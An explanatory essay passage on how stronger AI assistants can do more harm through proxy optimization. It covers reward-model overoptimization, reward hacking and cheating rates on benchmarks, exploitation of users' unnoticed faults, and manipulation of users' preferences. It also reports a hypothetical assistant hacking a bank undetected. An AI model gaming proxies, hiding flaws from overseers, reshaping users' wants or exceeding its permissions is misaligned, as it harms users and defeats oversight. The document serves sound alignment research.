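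Designers therefore have to judge a system's power to act separately from its intelligence. A recommender that understands little can harm many people, while an assistant that understands people well but can only make suggestions may do little harm. Power also includes the ability to do things that can't be undone. For example, a tidying robot might shred a letter that its owner can't replace, even if it later recognizes the mistake.

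### The same proxy under a stronger search

A system can also become more harmful without any change in its goal, just by searching harder. Suppose a recommender ranks items by clicks, and

clicks = V + T

V is how much the user values an item, and T is how tempting it is. The two are independent, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0. V has a variance of 1 and T a variance of 4, so items differ more in how tempting they are than in how much she values them. Temptation leaves her with regrets, so on reflection an item is worth V − 0.5T to her.

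On average, an item's clicks divide between V and T in proportion to their variances. If an item scores c clicks, its expected V is c/5 and its expected T is 4c/5. Its expected reflective value is

c/5 − 0.5 × 4c/5 = −c/5

The table shows what happens when the recommender picks the most clickable of 1, 10 or 1,000 items.

| Items to choose from | Expected clicks | Expected V | Expected T | Expected reflective value |
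|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.44 | 0.69 | 2.75 | −0.69 |
| 1,000 | 7.25 | 1.45 | 5.80 | −1.45 |

All three recommenders have the same goal and the same information about the user. The one with 1,000 items finds things she values more, but temptation rises four times as fast as value.

The harm depends on how bad temptation is for her. If each unit of T lowered an item's value to her by 0.25 instead of 0.5, searching harder would make no difference to her, and if temptation were harmless, the best of 1,000 items would be worth +1.45. The designers could also improve the proxy first. If they removed enough of the most tempting items to reduce the variance of T to 1, and T still followed a bell curve, the best of 1,000 would be worth +1.15 even if each unit of T still lowered an item's value by 0.5.

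*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general formula for this split. If a proxy's only fault were independent noise of this kind that did the user no harm, a higher proxy score would always mean a higher true score on average. In their experiments, the researchers used one large reward model (another name for the preference models that developers use to train assistants) in place of people's real judgement, and trained smaller ones on its output to serve as proxies. But when they selected a language model's answers for a high proxy score, the true score rose and then fell.

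If the system picks the best of n answers, the true score follows

true score = d × (α − β × d)

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the proxy. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β), and further selection makes it worse. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully with up to 60,000. Their main explanation for the fall is that proxies learn patterns that hold for ordinary answers and fail for extreme ones. For example, longer answers may be better up to a point, and a proxy that has seen only that range will keep rewarding length. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more data, held up better.

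Outcomes can also worsen suddenly. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested simulated agents on nine faulty proxies in four settings, including traffic control and blood sugar management. In one test, an agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller models let the cars join, which slowed the traffic a little, but larger models stopped them before they could join, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the stopped cars never reached their destinations.

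Five of the nine proxies led to a drop in the true score, and in four of those the drop came abruptly as the model grew. Good behaviour from a weak assistant is therefore limited evidence of how a stronger one with the same goal will behave. In a video game where the proxy rewarded surviving without shooting, however, larger models usually flew better and also earned a higher true score.

### Do newer models exploit proxies more?

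The evidence on model size is mixed. Gao and colleagues compared two sizes of language model and found that the larger one exploited the proxy no more than the smaller one. Their models could not deliberately manipulate a proxy, and they warned that their results might not hold for models that can.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found that the effect of a more capable assistant depends on the judge. They trained models of four sizes to write stories, using a smaller language model as the judge and a larger one to measure true quality. With a judge that reasoned before its verdict, the largest writer's quality peaked after about 130 training steps and then declined. The second largest peaked at about step 320, and the two smallest at around step 460, near the end of training. With a judge that gave only a verdict, larger writers reached higher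 quality and showed no such early decline.

The reasoning judges had been more accurate on a fixed test, so accuracy on ordinary examples was a poor guide to how reliable a judge would remain during training. Larger judges generally helped, even when they were larger than the writer. "True quality" here is another model's rating, and a high rating didn't rule out odd results. In one highly rated run, 94% of the stories had the same opening line.

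Other researchers measure reward hacking, which means raising a measured score without doing what the task was for. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The Claude models were also among the most successful at the tasks themselves, so capability alone doesn't determine the rate. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, notes that DeepSeek-V3 cheated only 0.6% of the time. R1-Zero is V3 with further training by trial and error, so that training may explain the difference. The survey does not infer any general effect of scale from comparisons between models.

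*EvilGenie* (2025) found no significant trend in cheating over time across developers, but cheating declined among Anthropic's reasoning models as they became more capable. The set of problems was fixed, so newer models may have had less need to cheat. Cheating was much more common on problems with ambiguous instructions. There were only nine of those, but the finding matters here because most of what users want is ambiguous.

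*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues, more pessimistically, that reward hacking is a structural consequence of optimising proxies with capable models. The 0% rates suggest that it isn't inevitable at the level of capability tested. A fairer reading is that capability makes exploits possible and training affects whether a model uses them. Researchers can inspect the solution to a programming task to see whether the model cheated, but they have no equivalent check on whether someone was glad she watched a video.

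### What better understanding fixes

A more capable assistant should misread fewer of its user's choices. It could think of an allergic guest when the user picks rice flour, without having been told of one, and work out three meals when the user picks a whole chicken. It should also be better at noticing when it needs to ask. The user would then spend less time correcting it and could safely give it more to do.

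Some mistakes would remain, because even a very intelligent assistant can't work out which friend is coming on Saturday. Understanding the user better also helps her only if the assistant's goal is to serve her rather than to collect clicks. Even a small error in that goal can do severe damage when the assistant plans far ahead. Marklund and colleagues proved this for goals that slightly confuse means with ends.

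### When the user can't check the work

While the assistant is weaker than the user, she can usually tell whether it has done well. As it overtakes her, she will increasingly have to rate work that she can't check, and her ratings will reflect what she believes happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early example, in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand learning to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared to be grasping it, so people rewarded it.

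Lang and Forré propose that the assistant should treat a person's rating as a judgment of what she believed she saw. Suppose a programmer values working code at 3 and a security hole at −10. Her assistant writes a program that works but has a security hole she doesn't notice. She rates it 3, although it is worth −7 to her.

If the assistant assumes her rating reflects what the program contains, and it knows from other ratings that working code is worth 3, it will conclude that she doesn't mind security holes. If it assumes the rating reflects what she believed the program contained, it will learn only that she likes working code, not how she feels about holes. But if she spots a hole in another working program and rates that one −7, the assistant can work out that a hole is worth −10.

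Lang and Forré prove a general version of this. The assistant can recover a person's values despite her mistakes if it knows what she believes about each thing she rates, and if those beliefs are varied enough to account for everything that could happen. If she never notices security holes, her ratings are equally consistent with hating them and liking them.

Nobody could write down everything a person believes about an assistant's work. Lang and Forré show that a richer model of those beliefs could be used instead, if it can represent everything the true model can and leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building one from the concepts that large language models have already learned. Their work is theoretical, and a real assistant might be wrong about what its user had noticed.

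Only an assistant with a good model of its user could use this method, and it could use the same model to predict which faults she is likely to miss. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tested how well language models predict what an automatic evaluator will accept. In all three model families, versions trained to follow instructions predicted this better than the original versions. For Llama 3, the score rose from 0.65 to 0.82. Visible cheating appeared only in models that had this ability. Safety training could partly suppress the cheating, but the ability remained. So an assistant that doesn't exploit its user's blind spots may still know what they are.

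### Changing what the user wants

An assistant can also satisfy its user by making her easier to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the hypothetical example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant is trained with rewards for her future satisfaction. It has learned that people are happier when it soothes their worries about health than when it keeps encouraging them to eat well, so it soothes Alice's worries. She ends up eating badly and feeling content, which would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

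Most training methods assume that what people want is fixed, so they don't specify whether to use the earlier or the later Alice's preferences. If the assistant maximizes the sum of her satisfaction as she feels it at each moment, it can gain by changing what she wants, even at an initial loss. In another example, showing Bob conspiracy theories scores −100 the first time, because he dislikes them. That first showing also turns him into a believer, so each later one scores +100. The total is −100 after one step but +100 after three.

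Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon, meaning how far ahead the assistant plans, is safe in general. A shorter horizon rules out influence that takes many steps and gives the assistant less reason to influence the user slowly, but it also makes the assistant ignore long-term harm. For example, clickbait raises engagement today and erodes trust later, so a recommender that looks only one step ahead will choose it, while one that looks further may not.

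They also compare eight definitions of what an assistant should aim for when people's wants can change, and find faults in all of them. The table shows six of the definitions.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Hers at each moment | The assistant gains by making her easier to please |
| Hers at the end | Her earlier objections to being changed count for nothing |
| Hers at the start | The assistant may hold her to wants she has outgrown |
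| What she would have come to want without the assistant | It gives up on helping her to improve on that |
| One set of preferences singled out as correct | Someone has to decide which set is correct |
| Every version of her, each of whom must prefer the result to no help at all | Often the assistant can only do nothing |

An assistant that served reflective preferences would belong in the fifth row. Choosing the right preferences would still leave a problem, because acting on them can change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate living as a poet.

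These examples show what certain goals would reward, but they don't measure how often real systems act this way. Assistants don't have to be very capable to influence people. The experiment on X's feed found that a recommender had shifted people's political opinions. More capable assistants can also influence people in ways that take planning, such as a month of well-timed reassurance about crisps. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help friends whose wants change, even without a theory of how to do it.

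### How well must an assistant understand its user?

One response to these possible risks from stronger assistants is to make an assistant corrigible while it is weak, so that its user can correct whatever goes wrong later. Christiano and the researcher Wei Dai disagreed in 2018 about whether an assistant with little understanding of people could be corrigible in any useful sense.

Christiano's plan for training such an assistant breaks each task into pieces small enough for a limited overseer to handle safely. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Dai objects that people can't help someone well piece by piece. They have to build up an understanding of the person, notice when a request is ambiguous, and balance what she asked for against her values and her need to stay in control. Much of this depends on knowledge they can't put into words, which would be lost when the task was split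 up. The resulting assistant would take requests too literally without realising it.

In Dai's example, a user asks an assistant to make some money, and it hacks into a bank undetected because it doesn't know that she would object. Christiano replied that this would be a failure of competence, which he expected a competent assistant to avoid. The assistant would be incorrigible if it hid the hack because it knew she would stop it. Christiano hoped that a corrigible assistant could start in a "basin of attraction", where it makes mistakes but the user's corrections keep bringing it closer to what she wants.

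Dai and Christiano were partly using the word differently, as Dai later acknowledged in a note on the post. Christiano used it to describe the assistant's aim, not its competence. He suggested that the assistant ask what to do given its best guess about the user's values, instead of which action is best according to that guess. Only the first question allows for the guess being wrong, which gives the assistant a reason to check with the user.

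Dai and Christiano still disagreed about safety. Dai thought that an assistant much worse than a typical person at modelling its user would either refuse many requests or make more mistakes than a human assistant. Christiano agreed that it would not be perfectly safe but didn't think it was bound to be more dangerous than a human, since modelling the user is only one of several things that affect safety. Another participant argued that an assistant must at least know which of its actions are important enough to check. Checking matters more when choosing a chief executive, for example, than when editing code, because a company may not recover from a bad choice, while a programmer can restore yesterday's version.

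The conditions for successful correction in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model suggest an answer somewhere between the two. An assistant has to avoid doing things its user can't see or can't reverse, but it doesn't need to understand everything she values. The undetected hack fails that test whatever the assistant intended, so Dai's example is a problem for the basin of attraction even if it should be called incompetence. Designers can make up for an assistant's poor understanding by limiting its power. For example, an assistant with no internet access doesn't need to know that bank fraud is wrong. These limits sacrifice more usefulness as assistants improve, because the assistants need that access to use their abilities.

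### Will habits of deference last?

An assistant that is less capable than its user may follow her instructions because she is usually right or because the decision is hers to make. The first reason disappears once the assistant is right more often than she is, but the second doesn't depend on who knows more. In the off-switch game, the assistant's incentive to wait for the user also shrinks as it becomes more certain of what she wants.

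The two kinds of assistant behave alike as long as the user is usually right. Designers who watch them can't tell from behaviour alone why they act as they do, and the assistant has the same problem with its user. The sudden changes that Pan and colleagues found are a warning, although they mostly compared separate agents of different sizes and did not study deference. But the falling rates of cheating among Anthropic's models suggest that training can limit bad behaviour as capability grows.

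Designers can look for cases that separate the two reasons before the assistant is stronger overall, because the capability gap differs by task. An assistant that can compare the price of every yoghurt in the shop already knows better than its user which is cheapest. If she asks for a more expensive one, it could point out the difference and then either buy what she asked for or overrule her. Buying it would be modest evidence that the assistant treats the choice as hers, since the stakes are low. Designers would learn more from higher-stakes decisions, but those are also where a wrong answer does the most damage.
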